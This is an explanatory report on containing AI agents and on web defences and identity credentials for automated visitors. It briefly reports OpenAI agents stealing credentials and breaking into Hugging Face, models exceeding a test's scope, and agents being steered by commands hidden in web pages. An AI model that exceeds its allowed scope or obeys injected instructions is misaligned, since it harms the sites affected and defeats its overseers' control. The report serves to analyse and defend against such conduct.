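The surest way to keep an agent off the internet is an air gap, the physical separation of a data centre from every outside network. It would remove the connections for metrics, logging and authentication in which OpenAI's red team found many flaws. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that a company would then have to station research teams at data centres around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports his view and that of an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who wrote in September that isolating models is harder than the public imagines but tractable.

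The value of an air gap depends on how risky the few remaining connections are. They look riskier than hoped, since the red team found a weakness in almost every service. But OpenAI could get much of the benefit without moving any staff by closing more of those connections one by one. Adler's objection is convincing against an air gap for all frontier research, but less convincing against one for a short test of an unusually dangerous model, which a small team could run on site.

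Offline work also makes some tests less realistic. OpenAI has described an evaluation, begun on 25 July, in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work more as a human attacker would. The institute told them which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another developer.

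The institute had a good reason to allow access. If a model does worse offline because it lacks a tool that any attacker could download, the test underestimates the danger, and the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Testers can reduce this problem by saving many tools in advance, but they may not predict which ones a capable agent would choose. Because a few tests need live access, OpenAI's rule, which covers "most evaluation", seems more sensible than an absolute ban, provided someone watches those tests closely enough to stop them.

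The measures after July have also delayed OpenAI's research. In August, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to check its safeguards. According to SC Media, the company had also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. These effects come from the whole response to the breach, so they do not show how much offline training alone slows research.

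### Who can check the rule, and who has to follow it

Nearly all the evidence that the barrier works comes from OpenAI, which built it, chose the models that attacked it and reported the results. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee OpenAI's decisions. METR's independent investigation of the July breach came before most of this work.

Outsiders would find it very hard to check this by reading records of what the agents did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic picked out 9.2 million transcripts from its own records for closer review and used its own models to examine them. Even so, it did not discover one January incident until August. The Next Web doubts that many other developers could search on this scale. It also reports researchers' claim that OpenAI's agents had used at least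 ten websites that the company had not disclosed. If the researchers are right, the companies' own lists of incidents are incomplete.

A rule against live access should be easier to verify than a promise that agents behave well. An outside auditor could list the cluster's external connections, ask why each one exists and try to get through it, without reading millions of transcripts. OpenAI would have to let the auditor in.

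OpenAI's rule applies only to OpenAI. Other developers can keep training agents on live websites and avoid the expense of building and updating a substitute. A company in a hurry therefore has some reason not to adopt the rule, even if it accepts the argument for isolation. Websites have to rely on their own defences against agents from such companies and agents that run on publicly available models.

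## Websites that shut out automated visitors

Websites were blocking automated visitors long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They built most of their defences to stop scraping, in which programs copy pages in bulk. More recently they have also had to decide how to treat an agent that visits on behalf of one person, for instance to buy shoes.

### From a polite request to a lawsuit

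The weakest tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that visiting programs should leave alone. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) classes it with terms of service as a "declarative" mechanism, in which the owner states a preference and relies on visitors to respect it. The report classes paywalls and blocking as "active" mechanisms.

Search engines have generally complied with robots.txt, but CADE's *IETF tackles AI scraping with new standards* reports that many AI scrapers ignore it and that nobody can enforce it. The file also lets a site owner name particular crawlers but not, for example, allow a page to appear in search results while refusing its use for AI training. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in January 2025 to make such preferences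 easier to express, according to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that members were still discussing which uses the signals should cover. A finished standard would help crawler operators who want to comply, but others could still ignore it.

A site can go further and block the known addresses of crawlers, or any program that gives a crawler's name in its user-agent string, the line in which software identifies itself. It can also slow down or refuse a visitor who opens hundreds of pages a minute. These checks catch crawlers that make little effort to hide, but miss more careful ones. Akamai, a web traffic company that sells protection against scrapers, says evasive scrapers generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots. Its commercial interest is a reason to treat the figure with some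 caution.

Agents that run on a customer's own computer are especially hard to detect. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) cites Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Comet's requests appear to come from the customer's home connection, and they have the same kind of user-agent string as Google's Chrome because both browsers use the same open-source code.

Many sites ask suspicious visitors to solve a puzzle, called a CAPTCHA, that is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. These puzzles stop simple scripts, but TollBit reports that some automated browser services can solve them.

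A login wall keeps out every visitor without an account, whether a person or a program. It stops anonymous scraping and lets the site link activity to an account. It doesn't stop an agent that logs in with its owner's password or a stolen one, or that registers its own account.

Owners can also sue, which works best against an identifiable company with assets and is little use against an anonymous operator. Recent results in the United States are mixed. Weld (2026) reports in *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit* that in November a judge again found Google's copyright claim against a scraping service deficient but let Google amend it. In December another judge largely refused to dismiss the social media company Reddit's claims against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian scraping company, according to Koenig (2026) in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*.

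A technical barrier may matter in court even if programs can get round it. dpa-AFX's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports an opinion by an advocate general, an adviser to the European Union's highest court, on a chatbot that uses news articles in its answers. He thought whether the chatbot had unlawfully copied an article depended partly on whether it had bypassed a measure such as a paywall. His opinion doesn't bind the court.

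### How many people a detector turns away

Any system that separates people from programs mistakenly refuses some people and admits some programs. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from a real site.

Suppose a site receives one million requests a day and 51% are automated, which is plausible because ORF Middle East reports that bots are now more active online than people. Suppose also the site's detector wrongly flags 1% of human requests and misses 10% of automated ones.

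| | Human requests | Automated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 490,000 | 510,000 |
| Refused | 4,900 | 459,000 |
| Admitted | 485,100 | 51,000 |

The detector refuses 4,900 human requests every day, but it looks good to the site's owner because these are only about 1% of all the requests it refuses.

The harm depends on how the mistakes are spread among visitors. If each person makes ten requests, the site has 49,000 human visitors a day. A detector that judged each visitor once, perhaps by their browser and network, would shut out 490 people completely. They might be the same people every day, because their browsers would look just as suspicious the next day. A detector that judged each request separately would refuse about 4,700 people at least once, but most of them could simply reload the page.

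If the owner made the detector stricter, so that it missed only 2% of automated requests but flagged 5% of human ones, the site would let through 10,200 automated requests and refuse 24,500 human ones. The share of refusals that affect people also depends on how much of the traffic is automated. On a site where only 5% of a million requests were automated, the original detector would refuse 45,000 automated requests and 9,500 human ones, so more than one in six refused requests would come from a person.

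A filter that misses 10% of automated requests is much more useful against scraping than against a break-in. It blocks nine-tenths of the requests a scraper makes to copy a whole site, but an intruder may need to get through only once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an agent that tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

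Even with a perfect detector, a website's owner would have to decide which automated visitors to admit. Cloudflare and Perplexity argued over this question in August 2025.

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Cloudflare's Corral, Singhal and colleagues accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. They wrote that Perplexity first used a crawler that identified itself, but when a site blocked it, Perplexity changed the user-agent string and sent requests from different networks. To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to forbid all bots from visiting them. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers. Cloudflare responded by removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots, according to Neowin's *Perplexity's stealth crawlers exposed in new Cloudflare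 report*.

Perplexity replied that it was fetching pages in real time for users who had asked a question, not crawling the web, and that an agent acting for a user deserved the same treatment as the user. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* points out that this reply reframed Cloudflare's main claim without disputing it.

Mike Masnick, who writes about technology policy, took Perplexity's side on the principle. In Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), he accepts that a site may reasonably block bots that collect text to train AI models. But he thinks Cloudflare confused this with fetching pages to answer a user's individual questions, which is what its test involved. Masnick gives an AI editing tool a list of the sources for each article so that it can check his facts. If robots.txt applied to such requests, a site's owner could decide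 which software people may use to read a public page.

Websites can distinguish between kinds of automated visitors. Akamai separates crawlers that collect training data or build search indexes from "fetchers", which retrieve a page when a user asks for it, and from agents that carry out whole tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity each give their crawlers and fetchers separate names, so a site could block one and admit the other, provided the companies use the names honestly.

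Perplexity's argument is therefore a good reason for sites to admit its fetchers, but it doesn't justify disguising them, because a user's permission can't override a site's refusal. As Chaffer argues, delegation should determine whom an agent acts for, and the platform's permission should determine where it may act. However, an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block, and a site may block it simply to keep out a competitor.

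### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shops while logged in to the customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store, and it sued the company in November 2025.

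In its complaint, which Chaffer quotes, Amazon accused Comet of "covertly posing as a human customer" by presenting itself as Chrome. Amazon also said that Comet had generated views of advertisements that no person saw, which Amazon had to filter out at some cost, and that criminals could exploit weaknesses in the agent to steal customers' data. Perplexity answered that Comet was the customer's authorised representative. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit an attempt to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

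The case first depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Comet's agent from customers' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that the agent had the customers' permission to access them but not Amazon's.

On 4 August an appeals court lifted the ban. The Indian Express describes this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the court's opinion, asks who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet shops. The process has several steps:

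1. The customer tells the assistant what to find.
2. The browser on the customer's computer loads a page from Amazon.
3. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers return instructions on how to navigate the site, and the customer's browser carries them out.

Perplexity compared what Comet's assistant does to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari merely displays pages, whereas the assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers. The court decided that the customer is the one accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals for using the assistant. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had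 urged the court to reject that reading.

The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. But the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its complaint on 21 September. The complaint now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*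 (2026).

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had trimmed the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). That ruling, the latest as of early December 2026, doesn't decide whether the claims are correct. The appeals court had left open a different result on different facts, for instance if Perplexity controlled the assistant so closely that Perplexity itself was entering Amazon's servers.

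In September, without waiting for the courts, Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use a customer's password without seeing it. If Amazon is right that Muse doesn't identify itself, Amazon's ability to block it suggests that a large company can detect at least some hidden agents. But Amazon's staff had already spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and few small shops could pay for that much work.

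### What automated visitors cost a site

Website owners pay to serve every request, including those that bring no reader or customer. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has seen bots' bandwidth use grow by 50% since January 2024, according to heise online's *Technical measures against the onslaught of AI crawlers*. Much of this comes from programs that copy its free image library for AI models. Digitpatrox quotes the foundation's complaint that its engineers must constantly block crawlers to prevent problems for readers.

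Small sites have the same problem and less money to deal with it. In *The AIETF arrives, and not a moment too soon*, the operator of a personal website reports that over 90% of its traffic is automated. He would be happy for AI models to train on his writing, but he pays for the bandwidth and wants crawlers to stop flooding the site. Some automated requests are wasted because the page hasn't changed since the bot's last visit. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Cloudflare's Galilee, Papper and Galloni count billions of such requests from well-behaved bots.

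Fraud gives site owners another reason to distinguish people from programs. Advertisers pay for human attention, so a site that counts an agent's visits as advertising views is charging for something it hasn't delivered. Criminals also use programs to try long lists of stolen passwords on login pages. Admitting every automated visitor would make these attacks harder to stop.

Owners also claim a right to control their property whether or not a visitor does any damage. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and says such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. This argument is strong for pages behind a login, where a mistake can cost a customer money, but weaker for public pages. Amazon also has commercial reasons to exclude agents, since it earns money from advertising and launched its own AI agents in 2025. It could use a rule against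 unsafe agents to shut out rivals as well.

### What the walls cost everyone else

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that barriers against AI companies would also stop useful programs. Journalists and researchers use crawling to find security flaws and investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old versions of websites, and shoppers rely on automated tools to compare prices (EFF, 2026). EFF accuses some companies of trying to write their business models into the IETF's standards. It also accepts that AI bots can strain a site's infrastructure and sometimes slow the site down (passage reprinted in Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*).

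The damage to archives is the hardest to repair. If a news site blocks an archive's crawler and later deletes an article, nobody can go back and save a copy. The site's owner could make an exception for the archive's crawler, but many owners use a filtering company's standard settings and may never think about archives.

Puzzles and behaviour checks can also exclude people with disabilities. A blind person can't solve a picture puzzle, so a site that offers no alternative shuts them out. Screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud, let people move around a page without a mouse, so a detector that expects mouse movements might mistake these users for bots. In the illustration above, people with disabilities could easily be among the 490 the site shuts out every day.

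Barriers can hurt the small sites they are supposed to protect. ORF Middle East expects sites that can't afford sophisticated defences to put their material behind paywalls or take it offline. Some would prefer to charge AI companies for access, but Masnick doubts that most would earn much. His own site has more than 80,000 articles, and he thinks even these are worth very little compared with the billions of items a model learns from. He expects the companies that collect the fees to do better, and the largest technology companies to become more powerful.

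These objections apply much more to some tools than to others. *Fighting bots is fighting humans*, a short post responding to the writer Molly White, rejects login walls, puzzles and paywalls because they make the web worse for everybody, but supports using robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers. Limiting how many pages each visitor may request is also a mild measure. It directly addresses running costs, and someone reading at normal speed would hardly notice it. A scraper can stay below the limit by spreading its requests over many addresses, but this makes scraping more expensive.

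Blocking agents can also turn away a site's own customers. Galilee and colleagues argue that an agent often acts for a paying person, and they propose that agents sign their requests so that sites don't have to either block them all or let them all in. Cloudflare sells services to both sides of such an arrangement, but its point about lost customers applies to any shop that wants to sell to people who use agents.

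### What these walls would have done in July

Barriers to scraping would have done little to keep OpenAI's agents off the live internet. If the bug-tracking page they opened first had refused automated visitors, they could have tried another site.

A login wall would have been most likely to stop the agents at the third link, the theft of credentials. If the dataset containing the exposed Hugging Face credentials had required an account, the agents might have missed them. But everyone else who wanted the data would have needed an account too, and OpenAI's agents could register accounts, as they did on the German-language wiki.

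A test to check that visitors are human would have been almost irrelevant at the fourth link, the break-in itself. Developers routinely use programs to upload and download models on Hugging Face, so the platform can't treat automation as a sign of an attack. An intruder's program with a valid credential may at first look like any other customer's. Once the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, they were already past any check on visitors to the website.

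Monitoring for unusual behaviour could have helped with the fifth link, late discovery, by alerting Hugging Face sooner. But it would not have revealed whose agents they were, so Hugging Face would still not have known whom to warn.

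## Digital credentials for agents and for the people behind them

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July but did not learn until a week later that they were OpenAI's agents. A reliable credential on each request might have identified them immediately. Several groups of companies are now designing such credentials.

Some of the designs show who runs an agent and what it may do. Others offer proof of personhood, which is evidence that a real human is behind a request, ideally without revealing who. The two solve different problems, though people often discuss them as one idea, and Search Engine Journal warns website owners that they are not interchangeable. A railway that sells a ticket to an agent needs to know whose agent it is, because someone has to pay and may later dispute the charge. The organisers of an online vote need to know that 1,000 votes came from 1,000 people, and knowing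 which program submitted each vote doesn't help them.

### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth, a protocol still under development at the IETF, lets an operator sign its agent's requests. The operator proves its identity to a website with the same kind of key pair that the website uses to prove its own identity under TLS.

1. The operator generates a public key and a matching private key.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a file at a standard address on its own website.
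3. When the agent requests a page, its software adds the address of that file, the times between which the signature is valid, and a signature calculated from these details and the name of the site it is visiting.
4. The site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the details or copied the signature from a request to a different site.

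A valid signature shows that the sender holds the private key linked to the operator's website. This is much better evidence of the sender's identity than the user-agent string, which is easy to fake. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from programs using the name of a popular AI agent. Attackers were testing stolen passwords, so every visit went to the sign-in page, and all of them failed. The security company Cequence, which supplied the figures, counted only about two-thirds as many genuine agent visits across five industries that week. If the real agent had signed its requests, the marketplace could have refused any unsigned request that used the agent's name.

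Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* points out that Web Bot Auth verifies an agent's provider but not whether the user authorised a particular action. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly compares the web's new identity systems to learning who is at the door without learning whether to open it. An agent that obeys a command hidden in a web page, for example, will still sign its next request validly. The signature also doesn't reveal which model is running or how closely the operator supervises it.

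Criminals can also buy a domain and publish a key, so a site needs some way of deciding which operators to trust. Cloudflare keeps a directory of known bots and agents for this purpose. Operators can apply for verified status, which requires an agent to identify itself securely, behave as it claims and commit no abuse. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) explains that Visa and Mastercard also use Web Bot Auth in their schemes for helping shops tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots.

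### Acting for someone without posing as them

Many agents now use their owner's credentials, so the records can't show whether the agent or the owner acted. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, imagines a malicious web page tricking an agent into exporting a company's customer list. The company's log would show only an ordinary export by an employee.

A January 2020 standard called OAuth Token Exchange can distinguish an agent from the person it acts for. A single token has a "sub" field that names the person who delegated the task and an "act" field that names whoever is carrying it out. The system that receives the token can then record that the agent made the export for the employee. Darinor says that most companies' agents don't use the standard.

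Identifying the agent and the person behind it doesn't settle what the agent may do. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an invented employee, Emily, who asks her company's assistant to get her access to a dashboard. Her login proves who she is, but if the assistant uses an administrator's account to help her, a persuasive colleague or a document with hidden instructions could get it to use the administrator's powers for something else. The article proposes that the system record the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. If the assistant asked for a different dashboard, the request system would refuse.

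Researchers worked out much of this before the incidents of 2026. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposes one token to identify the user, one to identify the agent, and one through which the user grants the agent limited authority. A related MIT Media Lab project, *Authenticated Delegation for AI Agents*, also aims to verify that agents are performing their intended task. This is harder, because no token can show that an agent booking travel chose the right train. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes that services be able to link an agent to a person or company legally accountable for the harm it does.

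Passing work from agent to agent remains a weak point. A token can list everyone in the chain, but according to Darinor, nobody yet enforces what the token records about them.

Some companies have started with a simpler system. On 13 November 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service agents, released the Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy. Agents use it to tell a site who they are and find out what they may do there. Fullstory's *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work* reports that Meta's Muse looks for the protocol first on every site it visits, and that the shopping platform Shopify has switched it on for all its merchants. Two months earlier, Amazon had complained that Muse did not identify itself.

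### Ezra and her four clients

A bank can tell from an operator's signature that a request came from, say, Meta's agent, but it can't distinguish between the millions of people who may use that agent. On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity scheme World ID, proposed the Trusted Agent Delegation framework to deal with this problem.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary personal assistant, Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells the example. When a client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which of the four authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. When a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords through her, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the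 other three, though neither the bank nor the shop has any complaint about Ezra herself.

According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, the framework rests on the principle that an intermediary shouldn't change the relationship between a site and its users, or anyone's responsibility for security. The framework has four levels of identification, and a site can ask for more of it when the risk is greater. For Ezra's bank, they would work roughly like this:

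| Level | What the bank can recognise | What it can do about the client who guesses passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ezra | Tolerate the guessing or ban Ezra |
| Session | One visit by Ezra | End that visit, though the client can send her back |
| Account | The same client across many visits | Refuse that client and keep serving the other three |
| Unique | The same person everywhere | Refuse that person even if they hire a different assistant |

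The identifier at the account level comes from the agent's operator or a third party. The unique level needs something that stays with a person everywhere, such as a government identity document or a World ID.

Cloudflare already offers some customers a tool of this kind. It flags logins and sign-ups made by a personal agent and lets the site block a single "hashed user ID". A hash is a code calculated from other data, such as a username. The same username always gives the same code, so the site can recognise a returning user, but it is hard to work out the username from the code except by guessing usernames and testing them. The bank could therefore block the code of Ezra's troublesome client without blocking Ezra.

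The framework also requires operators to act against abusive users that sites report, much as email companies act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence that operators do this before it verifies them. Many people would probably find this fair. In a survey of 2,026 American adults by the fraud prevention firm SEON, 65% said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. But an operator that acts on reports may lose paying customers, so a site would want some way to check that the operator had acted.

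The four levels help Ezra's bank more than they help the shop. An identifier can show which client Ezra was shopping for, but the client may still deny asking for the shoes. To settle the dispute, the shop needs a record of what the client authorised, like the one in Emily's example.

Much of the framework is still a plan. Rijo notes that Cloudflare did not name the members of the coalition that is supposed to develop it, and Biometric Update found no timetable. The framework mainly covers agents that run on an operator's servers, so agents on a user's own computer need separate treatment.

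### Tokens that show a person is present

On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced another scheme, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* (Tarre, 2026) describes how a website that already knows a user gives her browser anonymous tokens, which the browser can hand to other websites. For example, a shop where she has bought things for years might issue the tokens, and a news site could then accept one instead of showing her a puzzle.

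PACT's designers intend to make it impossible for the shop to follow her around the web. The shop would not see where she spends a token, and the news site would not find out who she is. Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)*, an explainer from a company that sells its own bot protection, describes the tokens as cryptographically blinded. Blinding is like sealing a document in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The shop signs the outside, and its signature goes through to the document without the shop ever seeing it.

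A computer can do this with one well-known method, illustrated here with small numbers. Every result is the remainder after division by 33. The shop signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and keeps the 7 secret. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which should give back the original number.

1. The browser chooses 17 as its token and 2 as a secret blinding number. It multiplies 17 by 2³ and gets 136, which leaves a remainder of 4. It sends the shop only the 4.
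2. The shop raises 4 to the 7th power and gets 16,384, which leaves 16. It sends back the 16.
3. The browser divides 16 by its blinding number, 2, and gets 8. This is the shop's signature on 17.
4. The browser gives the news site the token 17 and the signature 8. The site calculates 8³, which is 512 and leaves 17, so the token is genuine.

The shop has seen 4 and 16, and the news site has seen 17 and 8. Even if they share these numbers, they can't match them, because a browser with a different token, 23, and the blinding number 5 would also have sent the shop a 4. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the shop's secret power.

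Blinding hides only what the token itself would reveal. If the reader logs in to the news site, the site can identify her anyway. Both companies can also see her network address. If hardly anyone uses the shop's tokens, or if she spends one within a second of receiving it, the timing could identify her too.

PACT might use a different calculation, since nobody can yet inspect a working version. When Search Engine Journal wrote about the scheme, the companies had released nothing, not even a browser trial, and the publication expected a usable protocol to take years. Earlier schemes of this type did not spread far. Prosopo notes that one worked only in Apple's Safari and another never gained support from more than one browser maker. The makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox all back PACT, which improves its chances.

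A token would show that a person is involved, but she may only have given an agent its task and left. The news site's operators would still not know what the task was.

### One person, one credential

Tokens like these don't necessarily stop one person from appearing as many, because someone with accounts at several shops might collect tokens from all of them. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, proposes a stricter standard, under which an issuer would give each person at most one credential. The holder could use it at many services, but neither the services nor the issuer could link those uses. Someone who wanted to cast 1,000 votes would then need 1,000 people to help or hand over their credentials. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so one person might be able to vote five times on a site that accepted five issuers.

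To enforce the limit, an issuer has to recognise people who have already enrolled. World ID does this with a device called the Orb, which photographs a person's irises and calculates a code from them. World compares the code with those of earlier users and refuses anyone already enrolled. The user's phone stores the credential and can prove to a website that its owner has enrolled without revealing who the owner is. Each website receives a different number for the same person, so two websites can't use the numbers to connect her accounts.

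Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity told Biometric Update that World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. So more than half have not had the in-person check that makes it hard to enrol twice.

Privacy regulators have objected to the scheme in several countries. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data in Spain in March 2024, after complaints that it gave people too little information, had scanned minors and didn't let people withdraw their consent. In December 2024 the regulator in Bavaria ordered it to give users a proper way to have their iris data deleted, an order the company contested. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected from Kenyans. One issue in that case was whether people had consented freely when the company offered them cryptocurrency for their data.

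World says the Orb does not keep the photographs and that it splits each iris code into encrypted pieces held by separate organisations, so that none of them can read the code alone. This is a serious protection against a leak, but it doesn't answer the Kenyan objection about consent, and people have to trust that the device does what the company claims. The stakes are also higher than with a password, because nobody can replace an iris.

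PACT relies on existing relationships, so it doesn't need to collect biometric data, but it also can't guarantee one credential per person. A site that holds a vote needs that guarantee, while a site that uses credentials only to spare its readers a puzzle does not.

### Agents that decline to identify themselves

All these schemes depend on cooperation. A hostile agent can leave its requests unsigned and pretend to be a person, and many harmless agents already do so. Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026) reports that Arkose found personal agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time. Arkose sells tools for detecting agents, so it benefits from a low figure, and it made the count before Meta released Poppy.

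In September, the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent, a large telephone company's website began to receive a new kind of automated traffic, according to Cequence. It grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000 within three weeks. The programs identified themselves as an ordinary desktop browser, logged in, passed the extra security checks, read bills and put phones in shopping baskets. The release of a new browser version revealed that they were automated. The company's human customers took about two weeks to switch to it, whereas almost all of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated every machine at once. The telephone company judged the traffic harmless and let it continue under observation.

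Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* reports that Cloudflare wants identification to remain optional for agents, although a site may insist on it. Cloudflare compares an unidentified agent to someone using a VPN, a service that hides a user's network address. Such a visitor isn't necessarily untrustworthy but will "need to prove themselves more". The incentive for agents to identify themselves by signing is therefore supposed to be faster access. Bryan Becker, who presented Trusted Agent Delegation for Cloudflare, argues that agents that follow the rules must have more access, or people will switch to agents that break them.

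Requiring agents to sign their requests should work reasonably well on companies such as Meta and OpenAI, which don't want to lose customers and want shops to welcome their agents. Criminals have much less reason to sign. The requirement also creates a problem for people who don't use agents, because a site often can't tell whether an unsigned request comes from a disguised agent or from a person with a browser. If the site makes access harder for unsigned visitors, it makes access harder for people too, unless they can show that they are people. A strict signing rule for agents therefore creates demand for proof of personhood.

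Sites can reduce this burden by asking for credentials only where a mistake would do serious harm. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits in October, Cequence found that 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. About one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. A shop that asked for credentials only at the checkout would not need to check most visits.

A dishonest agent may also have a real credential that belongs to someone else. According to the blog rud.is (2026), PACT will lead to "token farming", in which people collect tokens in bulk for bots to spend. Blinding makes this hard to investigate, because an issuer can't trace a misused token back to the person who received it. Issuers could limit how many tokens each person gets, but a farm with thousands of participants would still have plenty. They could also require proof from the hardware that a token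 came from an approved device. According to the blog, this would bring back the main fault of Web Environment Integrity. Google abandoned that plan in 2023 after critics said it would let websites turn away people whose browser or device the sites didn't approve.

Sada makes a related criticism of older checks. He says that solving a puzzle proves only that a person was there at one moment, not what happened afterwards. This is partly true of his company's World ID as well, because someone who has looked into an Orb can lend or sell the use of their credential, or let an agent use it all day. World ID does make such arrangements harder for an abuser, who needs a new human accomplice for every extra identity.

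### Who decides which agents and people count

Cloudflare helps write the Web Bot Auth standard, runs a directory of approved agents, and sells the filters that apply it. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but raises concerns about this arrangement. To be listed, operators have to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and meet a traffic minimum, and Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. The article calls this both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. A student who builds an agent for 20 friends could sign every request correctly and still have too little traffic to qualify.

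The protocol lets anyone publish a key without Cloudflare's permission, and a site can keep its own list of operators it trusts. But few small sites will assess operators one by one. Cloudflare's directory has more than 800 entries and grows by about 50 a week, and its basic advice to most sites is to admit the agents it has verified. Most sites will probably take that advice, so Cloudflare's decisions will matter almost as much as if sites had to follow them.

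Search Engine Journal says that whoever becomes a trusted issuer of PACT tokens will help decide who counts as human online, and it expects the same few infrastructure companies to fill that role. People who are new to the internet, or who avoid large platforms on principle, may find no issuer willing to vouch for them. The critic at rud.is lists others who could lose out, including archivists, security researchers, people with less common browsers, and users of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

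PACT's supporters can answer that the present system already hurts such people. Tor users constantly have to solve puzzles because sites treat Tor's addresses as suspicious, and an anonymous token would let them through without revealing who they are. But a Tor user has to get the token from a site she has an established relationship with, and she may be using Tor to avoid such relationships. Whether PACT helps her depends on whether sites still let in visitors without a token.

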